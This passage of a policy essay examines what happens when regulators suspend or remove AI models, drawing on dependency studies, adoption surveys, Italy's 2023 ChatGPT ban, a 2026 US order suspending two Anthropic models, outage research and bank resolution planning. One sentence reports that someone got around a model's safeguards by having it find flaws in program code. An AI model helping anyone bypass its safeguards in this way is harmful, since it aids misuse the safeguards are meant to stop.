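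A business's backup tool may also rely on the same model as its main tool without the business knowing. An accounting firm that buys drafting tools from two companies may believe it has a backup, but if both tools send their requests to the same model, a single order suspending that model would disable both.

Models themselves depend on other models and datasets, some of them undisclosed. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) manually traced the models, datasets and tests behind 15 model families through technical reports. They recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps back. In all but one family, some dependencies were not named in the published record. All but one also relied partly on closed models, though many of the families were open. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence, but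 trained it on a dataset containing prompts that Llama 3.1 had rewritten for another dataset.

Most of this ancestry would not matter in a shutdown. Hong and colleagues distinguish static dependencies, where a developer uses the source once, from dynamic ones, where the product needs it in real time. A model trained on GPT-4's answers in 2024 would keep working if GPT-4 disappeared, but a product that filters every answer through another company's model would stop working if it lost that model, at least until its developer removed or replaced the filter. Only four of the 15 maps include a safety filter or another helper model that runs alongside the main one, though the true number may be higher because developers do not disclose everything.

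Ancestry could matter more if a regulator removed a model because of a flaw that its descendants might share. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 was repeating falsehoods from Claude 3, whose output the company had accidentally included in the training data. If a business's fallback descends from the suspended model, the regulator might want to check both models before letting the business continue. Hong and colleagues map only how developers made each model, so their work does not show which businesses use it.

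### What the adoption figures show

Official American statistics count the businesses that use AI but do not directly measure dependence. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% of businesses used it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December 2026 the share had reached about a quarter, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains, the survey used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services but now asks about any business function.

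Estimates of AI use also depend on who is asked. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that had adopted AI by the end of 2025 with the roughly 41% of individuals who said they used generative AI for work. Large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people, which explains part of the gap. But some employees also use AI where their firm has not formally adopted it, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper. Managers at these firms may not know that the work depends on AI.

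The working paper has the best evidence on how deeply businesses rely on AI. Among firms that used it, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms reported that it had reduced employment. This suggests that in early 2026 most American users could have carried on without AI, although more slowly. But the survey had no question about this, and a department that has taken on twice the work with AI's help might struggle without it even if it has lost no employees. Averages can also hide the few users that would worry a regulator most, such as hospitals with no fallback.

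The best evidence on market concentration comes from finance. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang et al., 2026) found that 76% of the financial firms surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. At least 33% of the firms must use both OpenAI's and Google's models, since those two shares add up to 133%.

Using two providers protects a business only if one can take over the other's work. A bank that answers customers with an OpenAI model and summarizes documents with a Google one may have two dependencies. The survey found that 63% of firms run internal workflows on outside models and 52% have begun to adopt agents, some only in pilots, but it doesn't show how many have tried moving a task between providers.

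The providers may also share infrastructure. According to the same survey, the three largest cloud companies serve more than 80% of the industry. Garvey and colleagues found that 43% of regulators but only 28% of firms were worried about concentration, probably in part because a firm that chooses a popular provider bears only some of the harm if the whole sector fails.

Older British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which found that outside suppliers provided a third of AI applications, up from 17% two years earlier. The top three model providers made up 44% of those that firms reported, and the top three cloud providers made up 73%. These percentages appear to count mentions, so they don't measure how much work each provider did or how critical it was. The Bank of England planned another survey for 2026, and a group it set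 up with the Financial Conduct Authority is studying dependence on outside model providers.

### When a whole country depends on foreign models

The June 2026 order against Anthropic also led governments to consider what their countries would lose. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, summarizes a Financial Times report on the British response. The Cabinet Office told the business department to assess urgently what would happen if British consumers and firms lost access to frontier models, the most advanced ones. Officials were to estimate what a few weeks without a new model would cost firms whose foreign competitors could use it, and to examine whether foreign users could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone fixed them.

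The review was due within weeks of August, but the government does not appear to have published any findings. Both questions concern access to the newest models, so even a full answer might reveal little about businesses that have built products on an older model and would lose it overnight.

Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies own and operate most of the rest. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, warned that servers in Britain could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access. A British hospital that switched to an open model in a local data centre might therefore still depend on an American company. However, these figures don't show how much capacity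 Britain needs, and even 0.1% might be enough to run a few essential services if the government had identified them and reserved the capacity.

The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) presents a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski. They recommend running frontier AI locally, negotiating guarantees of access between governments and listing the loss of access in national risk registers. They doubt that open models would be a sufficient fallback, because the best-known ones are Chinese and the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of them. If it persuaded its allies to do the same, the United States would control both Britain's main supply and its fallback.

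Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest reducing the need for frontier AI by fixing familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which the attacks documented so far exploited. They argue that for a country with limited money, this currently provides more protection than training an advanced model. An organization that has fixed these weaknesses would also have less to lose if its AI security tools stopped working.

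National dependence differs from the five-premise argument in that a regulator may hesitate to harm its own country's businesses but has less reason to spare foreign ones. Britain asked for an exemption from the June order and did not get one, according to The Next Web. Heavy use of a model by British hospitals may therefore do little to deter an American order, although it would make a British order harder to give.

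### How replaceable is any single model?

However, a business may be able to find a good substitute quickly because several companies offer models of similar ability. The most capable Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Developers also release new models so often that many businesses are used to switching. The British review assumed that firms adopt a new model as soon as it appears. Firms that can do that should also be able to leave a model quickly.

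This argument is strong for drafting, translation and much programming, where a person can see at once whether the new model is good enough. It is weaker for an insurer that must test its claims software for 40 days, because a new model every few months does not shorten the tests. Businesses may also get most of their practice at switching by moving to a newer version from the same developer, with the old one still available if something goes wrong. Two models with the same average score can make different mistakes, and a business that switches has to find the new model's mistakes. The most advanced models also have fewer rivals. The German Marshall Fund did not expect Chinese models to match Mythos 5 soon. The trade association techUK said the US military had "no adequate substitute" when it faced losing an Anthropic system in February 2026.

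A close rival can also weaken the case for removing a model. The June order followed reports that someone had got around a model's safeguards by asking it to read a program's code and find the flaws. Anthropic replied that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, anyone who wanted to misuse that ability could switch as easily as an honest customer. In the example, a perfect rival might reduce the disruption from 200 to almost nothing, but removing the model might then prevent almost none of the 60 units of harm that the regulator hoped to avoid. The regulator gains most from a substitute that does the ordinary work equally well but doesn't have the same fault.

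## What happens when a model disappears suddenly

The 200 units of disruption in the example are illustrative, but people have suddenly lost access to real models. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there in 2023, the United States forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in 2026, and ordinary outages interrupt one model or another several times a week. Researchers have measured some of the damage, and most of what they measured was smaller than a regulator might fear.

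### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT, then four months old, for everyone with an Italian internet address. Earlier that month OpenAI had paused the chatbot for four days because a fault let some users see other people's chat histories. Italy's data protection authority then ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales, according to Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*.

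Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, complained that many companies and young people used ChatGPT for work. The authority still kept the ban for four weeks, until OpenAI had added age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Under premise 3, the authority would have backed down. Perhaps it didn't because the harm was small, or because a data protection authority answers less directly to ministers than most agencies do.

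The ban removed a chatbot but not the products that other companies had built on OpenAI's models. For example, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot kept working. The Italian evidence is therefore about people who lost a tool, and we can infer little from it about businesses whose own services would stop.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, examined whether Italian programmers got less done. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy:

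effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

On the first two working days of the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organization were about 50% less likely to publish a release (a finished version of a program that others can install). Only 2.4% of these users published a release on an average day, so the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub did not fall, so the paper's summary overstates the result by calling it a halving of output. Users who listed no organization showed no effect. The estimate is also very imprecise, and given its standard error, the true fall could be anything from about a tenth to nine-tenths. From the third working day, the difference was no longer significant.

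Italians also looked for ways around the ban. They searched Google more often for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, which hides its users' locations. Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers probably lost time setting up these tools, which would explain why their output recovered so soon.

### Why the studies of programmers disagree

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), and reached a different conclusion. They compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after the ban began. Using broader measures of output, they found no significant overall effect, except that Italians closed fewer issues, GitHub's term for reported bugs and requests. Less experienced users did slightly better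 without ChatGPT. For two days they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed.

The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT in early 2023 often gave wrong answers that beginners could not recognize. It cites a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. This explanation may have been good then, but it would be a poor guide to the effects of losing a coding model in 2026.

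Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found a clearer loss. They studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. They measured productivity as the total number of projects a user started, changes they made to code and changes they proposed to other people's projects. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban and then returned to normal. Among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users showed no significant change.

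Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to time, because software projects take weeks and a study of a few days could miss the effect. But time cannot be the whole explanation, because their own weekly estimates show the largest fall, about 8%, in the first week of the ban, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall. A better explanation may be that the papers measure different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a user did any work of a given kind on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much they did. If programmers worked on as many days but did less each day, both results would follow. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky say their findings held when they used counts.

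The groups also differ in experience. Kreitmeir and Raschky's "less experienced" half includes anybody who joined GitHub from 2017 onwards, so some had six years' experience, while the novices in the other study were much newer. That might explain part of the gap between a small gain and a 15.2% loss, but the two results still have opposite signs.

The papers also disagree about substitutes. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Italians could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither was publicly available in Europe at the time, and Bertomeu and colleagues likewise date Bard's European launch to July 2023. Copilot was available, but it cost money. Bonabi and colleagues looked for signs of switching to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in other languages. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the fully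 supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They regard these declines as similar, although some switching would produce a gap in that direction.

All three estimates probably understate the effect of a complete ban, because some of the Italians still had access to ChatGPT through a VPN. Many companies forbid their staff to use VPNs, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, so a ban like Italy's may hurt businesses that follow the rules most. Even so, most firms could easily bear a 6.4% loss for a month, which is less than they lose to staff holidays.

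### What share prices measured

Bertomeu and colleagues found a larger effect on the stock market. They sorted Italian companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or speed up, and compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the shares of the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than those of the less exposed. Smaller and newer companies suffered most. Shares in Expert.ai, which sold software for analysing text and had just added GPT to its platform, fell about 8% on the day the ban was announced.

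The fall in share prices was too large to reflect only one month without a chatbot. A company that investors value at 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it made no profit for a month. Investors must have expected a more lasting effect, and the prices did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban made investors doubt whether Italian companies could count on such tools in future. If so, even a brief suspension may do lasting harm by showing that the regulator is willing to suspend a model.

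The 9% is also a difference between two groups of companies. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, so the less exposed companies may have gained some of what the others lost. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article by the same team, focuses on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts based in Italy published fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and their forecasts became less accurate. These are more direct signs that people's work suffered, but they come from one profession.

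### Building with a model and running on one

Outages provide many more cases of a model suddenly becoming unavailable than bans do. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 709 disrupted software developers' access to an AI company's models for between one hour and a day. OpenAI's disruptions of this kind total 887 hours and Anthropic's 838, each roughly 5% of the period, though some may not have affected every customer.

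Wu used the outages to study people who run trading bots on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on Base, a cheaper network built on top of it. Many of these bots look for a cryptocurrency that is cheaper on one exchange than on another and trade to profit from the difference. Owners launch a new bot by publishing a small program called a contract. Both networks permanently record new contracts and trades, so Wu could see whether an outage stopped people from building bots, stopped the bots from trading, or both.

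Outages at AI providers slowed the creation of new blockchain contracts. During hours when OpenAI had an outage, bot operators on Base created contracts at 0.76 of the normal rate (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.99). On Ethereum, the creation of new trading contracts fell to 0.68 of normal. The slowdown also lasted longer than the outage. After an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of Ethereum users releasing a new trading contract was a third below normal that day and again two days later. It seemed to rebound on the third day, though not significantly. Over the four days, the loss was about 15%.

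The existing bots kept trading. Across all the outages, trades that exploit price gaps stayed at 0.99 of their normal rate on Ethereum and 1.00 on Base. Forced sales of borrowers' assets, which happen when the assets lose too much value, did fall sharply. These sales come in bursts when prices move, and the fall did not reliably start and stop with the outages, so Wu leaves it unexplained.

Wu cannot see which operators used which AI tools, and the drop in building is clearer in some results than in others. When Wu counted outages at every AI company instead of only OpenAI's, the number of trading contracts created per hour on Base did not fall. But the same operators kept publishing contracts unrelated to trading, which makes it less likely that they had stopped work for some other reason.

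The result distinguishes two kinds of dependence that look the same in a customer count. Suppose two companies send a hosted model the same number of daily requests. At the first, programmers use the model to write the company's booking software. At the second, the booking software sends each customer's message to the model and acts on the answer. If the model vanished, the first company could still take bookings the next day, although the next version of its software would be late. The second couldn't take any until it connected another model or had staff take bookings by phone.

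The trading bots are an extreme example of the first kind. They have to decide within milliseconds, and a request to a hosted model takes seconds, so they could hardly have used one while trading. Their resilience does not suggest that Khanmigo would survive an outage. That resilience may also be temporary, because the bots' owners have to keep rewriting them as markets and software change. After several months without a coding model, an old bot might still run but no longer make money.

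People can also keep a model's benefits after losing access to it. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the agents kept their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. A service whose staff use a model to help them answer customers may therefore lose much less than one where the model answers customers directly.

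### Four days without any language model

During the Italian ban and most outages, people can still use some other AI tool. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when they have none. Frequent users in South Korea agreed to give up all language models for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Ten people completed the study properly, including six students, a junior software developer and a private English teacher.

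They coped mainly by doing less or by putting tasks off until the four days were over. One stopped polishing emails to a professor, and the English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took much longer. Several were reluctant to ask colleagues for help, but two who did ask found it more useful than a model. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

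Delaying work would be a poor strategy if the models were not coming back. The participants knew when they could catch up, as users in an outage more or less do, but users after a revocation would not. One participant said she would have stayed out of the study if she'd had a coding assignment due that week, so the people the loss would have hurt most may have been the least likely to take part.

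The developer said he "can't even catch a bug" because he had got used to copying code back and forth without fully understanding it. The customer-support agents had the opposite experience. Perhaps people learn from a model when they have to judge and adapt each suggestion, and forget their skills when they pass its work along. The study had ten volunteers, too few to show how common either outcome is.

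### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defending computer systems. The government then learned of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

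The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody but left its older ones running. OpenAI had been able to confine the Italian ban to Italy because an internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and argues that a narrow weakness did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the White House's council of science advisers, defended the decision, saying that anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos. But Axios'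 *They screwed us* (2026) reports that its sources thought haste and clashing personalities had led the government to use a blunt instrument.

The government restored access in stages, starting with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for users it could identify. On 26 June it allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The set comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order.

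Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, so customers still faced a minor inconvenience after the suspension ended. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and to tell them quickly about serious weaknesses.

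As in Italy, a suspension of a few weeks was long enough to make the developer change something. Persuasion had apparently not worked. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company was also preparing to go public, and investors would have disliked the risk that the government might switch off its models again.

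### What customers lost

Customers complained at once. More than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They argued that the order took the best models away from the people who find and fix security flaws. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said it cut short companies' tests of what such models could do for their defences.

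IANS Research's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026) describes a heavier loss for companies that had already embedded the models in their development and security work, because they lost a working tool overnight. It also warns that five or six of a company's software suppliers may rely on the same model.

No customer seems to have published a measured loss, however, and losses may have been small. Forrester's *Total Recall* says most large companies had not yet built anything important on the new models, and it considers substantial damage unlikely. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) agrees that the immediate effect was limited, because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Both firms sell advice on this kind of risk and had reason to exaggerate the damage, so their restraint is fairly convincing.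 IANS Research could still be right about the few security teams that had adopted the models early.

Anthropic's figure of hundreds of millions of people is compatible with this. It is the number of people the model had reached, and hardly any of them could have come to depend on it in three days.

Forrester adds that the next suspension may come later in a model's life, when the same order would do far more harm. Its advice includes listing every task tied to a particular model. Gartner told affected customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to its older models, and to pause any work that could not tolerate a change in quality or behaviour. A company that follows this advice might stop a service even though a substitute is available, because nobody has tested the substitute. Some of the disruption from a sudden removal comes from these precautionary pauses, which testing substitutes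 in advance would prevent.

A limited first release reduces the number of customers who face such decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If a regulator finds a problem at that stage, most businesses will still be waiting for access. They may fall behind competitors who have it, but their existing systems will keep running.

Anthropic knew which organizations had access to Mythos 5 but could not check the citizenship of their employees, so it still had to disconnect all the organizations. A limited release makes a targeted order possible only if the developer's records show which users the order covers.

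### Models in use for years, and several at once

None of these cases resembles the second row of the example, in which a regulator wants to remove a two-year-old model.

| Case | Time in use before the loss | Length of the loss | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 4 months | 4 weeks | Copilot, or ChatGPT through a VPN |
| Fable 5 | 3 days | 19 days | Anthropic's older models and all rivals |
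| AI outages in Wu's analysis | Varied | 1 to 24 hours | Usually other companies' models |
| Korean diary study | Varied | 4 working days | No language models |

The two government orders may also not be typical. If premise 3 is true, the suspensions that happen will look mild, even if the ones that don't happen would have been very harmful. Italy and the United States both acted early, as we would expect from the example. Their experience is good evidence that a government can remove a new model without much damage, but it can't show that fears about removing an established one are exaggerated.

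A sudden removal would probably do more harm after years of use. The Italian programmers had all written code without ChatGPT five months before the ban. A team that has hired only people trained with AI could not go back in the same way, and the 15.2% fall among novices suggests that it would lose more than an experienced team. More products would also need the model to run. Because customers move on to newer versions, the removal would hurt most if it covered all of a developer's models, and no government has yet imposed that on businesses at large.

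Losing several models at once could matter even more, because in every case except the diary study people still had alternatives. This could plausibly happen. When Anthropic checked its claim that other models could do the same as Fable 5, all eight it tested, including three from rivals, produced the most worrying result in the report. The company warned that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would essentially stop all new releases of the most advanced models. A regulator that treated companies equally might therefore have to suspend the models that stranded customers would switch to.

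A failure at a shared supplier could also take down several models at once. Most of the outage reports in Wu's registry give no cause. Of the disruptions at AI companies that do have a stated cause, 27% began with a cloud provider, which may serve several model developers. These cloud failures are the closest thing to a test of losing several models together, though they usually end within hours.

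Researchers should be able to get better evidence on the products that need a model to run. They could compare the outage times in Wu's published registry with, for example, the number of unanswered messages at companies that use a hosted model for customer service. The companies would have to share their records, and the results would cover only short losses that everyone expected to end. But a regulator could use measurements from the first day of a loss to estimate the effects on the forty-fifth, with more confidence than the Treasury had when prosecutors asked about HSBC.

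## Bank resolution planning

Bank regulators had a similar problem long before AI regulators did. A bank is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that the government will rescue it. In March 2008 US authorities helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, and in early September they took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. About a week later they let another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt. Markets panicked, and the next day the authorities rescued the insurer AIG.

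A promise never to rescue a bank again would have been time-inconsistent, so governments also tried to make closing a bank less harmful. Their main tool is the resolution plan, or living will, which sets out how to close a failing bank while its critical functions continue. A critical function is a service whose sudden stop would seriously harm people or firms beyond the bank's direct customers.

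### Why closing a bank does so much harm

When a furniture maker goes bankrupt, a court freezes its debts, and its creditors may wait a year or more for their money. A bank's creditors include families whose wages are in their accounts and companies that have to pay their staff, and they can't wait that long. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) adds that a disorderly failure may spread to other banks and forces hurried sales of the bank's assets, which destroys much of their value.

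Lenders who expect a rescue charge a bank less interest, because they think they will get their money back even if it fails. CORE Econ's *Too big to fail*, part of an online economics course, splits this discount into three parts:

discount = P(distress) × P(rescue, if in distress) × (lenders' loss without a rescue − their loss with one)

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of getting into distress each year, and its lenders would lose 40% of their money without a rescue and nothing with one. If they think a rescue is 80% likely, they can accept 0.64 percentage points less interest than if no rescue were possible. If a resolution plan convinces them that a rescue is only 20% likely, this discount falls to 0.16 points. These figures are invented, but CORE Econ reports 106 real estimates of the discount from 19 studies, ranging from about zero to 3.5 points. The discount is a rough gauge of whether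 lenders believe the government would let the bank fail. No similar measure exists yet for AI developers.

### How a planned closure works

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to write living wills showing how they could go through bankruptcy without serious harm to the financial system. The Act also lets the FDIC, the agency that insures deposits, wind down a failing bank's parent company if bankruptcy would be too disruptive. The Financial Stability Board's Key Attributes, an international standard from 2011, list the powers that every country's authority for handling failing financial institutions should have.

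Planning starts with the bank's critical functions, such as taking deposits, making payments and lending. Much of what a large bank does is not critical. For example, if its merger advisers stopped work, their clients could hire advisers from another bank.

The bank then works out what each critical function needs. A payment service, for example, needs staff, software, a data centre and access to the systems through which banks pay each other. The Prudential Regulation Authority's rules on "operational continuity in resolution" require large banks in Britain to keep records of these services and who provides them. The contracts must let the services continue during a resolution, whether the provider is an outside company or another part of the same group. Otherwise the authorities might close a subsidiary without realising that it employs the people who run the payments.

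A resolution plan must also settle who bears the losses. Under the FSB's standard, the largest international banks must have equity and loss-absorbing debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Suppose a bank with 100 of risk-weighted assets has 8 of equity and 10 of this debt, and loses 9. The shareholders lose their 8, the debt holders lose 1, and the authority turns the remaining 9 of debt into shares. This process, called a bail-in, gives the bank capital again without using taxpayers' money. A bank cannot count debt held by other banks subject to the standard, because its failure would then weaken them too.

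Under the Key Attributes, the authority should step in before the bank's equity has run out. For a short period, usually up to two business days, it can stop the bank's trading partners from cancelling their contracts merely because the bank has entered resolution. In that time it moves the critical functions to a buyer or to a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the authority controls until it finds a buyer. If the transfer goes well, customers can still use their cards on the next business day. The bad loans can stay in the old bank, which the authority winds down over months or years.

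### Weak plans and real failures

In 2014 the FDIC's board called the resolution plans of the first big banks "not credible", and the Federal Reserve criticized their assumptions as "unrealistic or inadequately supported", according to GlobalCapital's *What a way to make a living (will)*. The article suggests that the regulators might have had a political motive, since a bank that cannot plan its own closure is easier to break up. It also argues that writing a credible plan was nearly impossible.

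In 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. Wells Fargo did not correct all the faults in time, so the agencies temporarily barred it from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank companies. The penalty took nothing away from existing customers, so it was much easier to impose than closure. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies release 'living wills' for largest banks* (2025) reports that the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones had to submit plans in July 2025, and that the agencies published parts of them.

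In its final evaluation of the reforms, the Financial Stability Board (2021) found that they had made banks more resilient and easier to resolve, and had benefited society overall. The 2020 draft reported that, at the end of 2018, 21 of the 26 largest international banks it analysed already had the loss-absorbing funds that the standard would require from 2022. It also compared 58 important banks with 13 that had failed in earlier crises. Relative to risk-weighted assets, 46 of the 58 had enough loss-absorbing funds to cover the losses and new capital needs of all but the worst quarter of those failures.

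Other figures were less encouraging. The average bank in the largest group still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions. The discount on big banks' borrowing had fallen since 2012, but only to about its pre-crisis level. Authorities had resolved just three systemically important banks, and governments were still using public money to support smaller ones.

The figures mostly measure preparation. The Financial Stability Board acknowledges in the final report that it had to rely on indirect evidence because so few banks had gone through resolution. *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, an article by the economist Martin Hellwig, argues that resolving the most important banks was "still not viable", partly because bail-ins lacked political acceptance.

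When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured. The authorities could have let uninsured depositors bear some of the loss, but they guaranteed all the deposits and opened an emergency lending facility for other banks. Credit Suisse, which failed the same month, had a resolution plan on file, but the Swiss authorities arranged a merger with its rival UBS instead.

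Zhang (2025), in *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*, gives two reasons why living wills go unused in a panic. They deal with the failure of one bank, while officials in a panic need to reassure the whole system. Officials also won't risk an untested tool in a crisis, especially when depositors with political connections are asking for protection. In a law review article, Zhang (2026) writes that during the panic over SVB "nobody seemed to bother" with living wills or orderly resolution.

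That is slightly too harsh on the wider approach. The FDIC did put SVB's business into a bridge bank, and sold most of it to First Citizens two weeks later. Customers kept their accounts, and the authorities did not protect the shareholders. Officials kept the service running but were unwilling to impose losses on large depositors. Keeping the service running is the more relevant part for anyone planning to revoke an AI model. The FDIC had plenty of practice at this because it had closed hundreds of smaller banks after 2008, which supports Zhang's point that officials use the tools they know. Zhang wants Congress to extend the resolution system to "almost-too-big-to-fail" firms so that regulators can practise on them.

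### When the developer fails

If OpenAI ran out of money, its models would not become more dangerous. Another company could run them, just as a bridge bank can run a failed bank's payments. The cloud host is an obvious candidate because it already stores the weights and owns the servers. It would also need the software that serves the model, the safety filters, the staff who watch for misuse, and the versions that customers have fine-tuned.

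The equivalent of loss-absorbing funds would be money to keep the servers running until a buyer appeared. If running the servers cost a hypothetical $5 million a day, 90 days would cost $450 million. A special power to stop suppliers from cancelling contracts would matter less than it does for banks. American bankruptcy law already prevents most suppliers from cancelling just because a customer has gone bankrupt, and financial contracts are the main exception.

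Customers have less protection. According to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a business with a licence to a bankrupt developer's weights can probably choose to keep its rights, but one that only buys access to the model may not be able to. Khan Academy would be in the weaker position. A resolution plan could help by requiring whoever takes over the model to take over the customers' contracts too.

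The same approach works for some kinds of misconduct. If a developer defrauded its investors, a regulator could bar it from the business and transfer the model. If the developer falsified its safety tests, nobody would know whether the model was safe, and the new operator would have to test it before offering it to everyone again.

New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* proposes turning failed "Systemically Important Technology Institutions", including big AI providers, into public utilities. Levies on the industry would pay for this, and the government would buy only tangible infrastructure and proven intellectual property, at a price that excluded hoped-for growth. The plan is meant for developers that have collapsed financially and does not cover those whose models are dangerous.

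The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by Matthew Scherer, objects to the comparison with banks. The report says that in November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief floated a government "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark after public outrage. Scherer argues that the collapse of a technology company would not spread as a bank's can. This seems right about one important way that failure spreads, because a bank failure can make depositors flee other banks, while the failure of an AI developer would send customers to its rivals. But he is arguing against rescuing investors, and a bridge operator could keep a hospital's software working even if the developer's shareholders lost everything.

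### When the model is the danger

Authorities can transfer a failed bank's payment service to a new owner and leave the bad loans behind because the two are separate, and customers can safely keep using the service. An AI model's useful and dangerous abilities are in the same weights, so an unsafe model would be just as unsafe on another company's servers, and transferring it would create more copies to guard.

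A filter can sometimes repair a suspended model. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended this way, though Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* notes that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose its controls. When a repair is likely, a resolution plan has to get customers through a few weeks and specify what evidence would let the model return. When no repair works, the plan has to move customers' work permanently to something else, such as another model, older software or people.

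| Step in a bank's plan | If the developer has failed | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Identify critical functions | List the customers whose loss of the model would harm other people | Make the same list, and stop any use that is itself dangerous |
| Map what they need | Record the staff, servers and software that run the model | Record what each customer needs to work without it |
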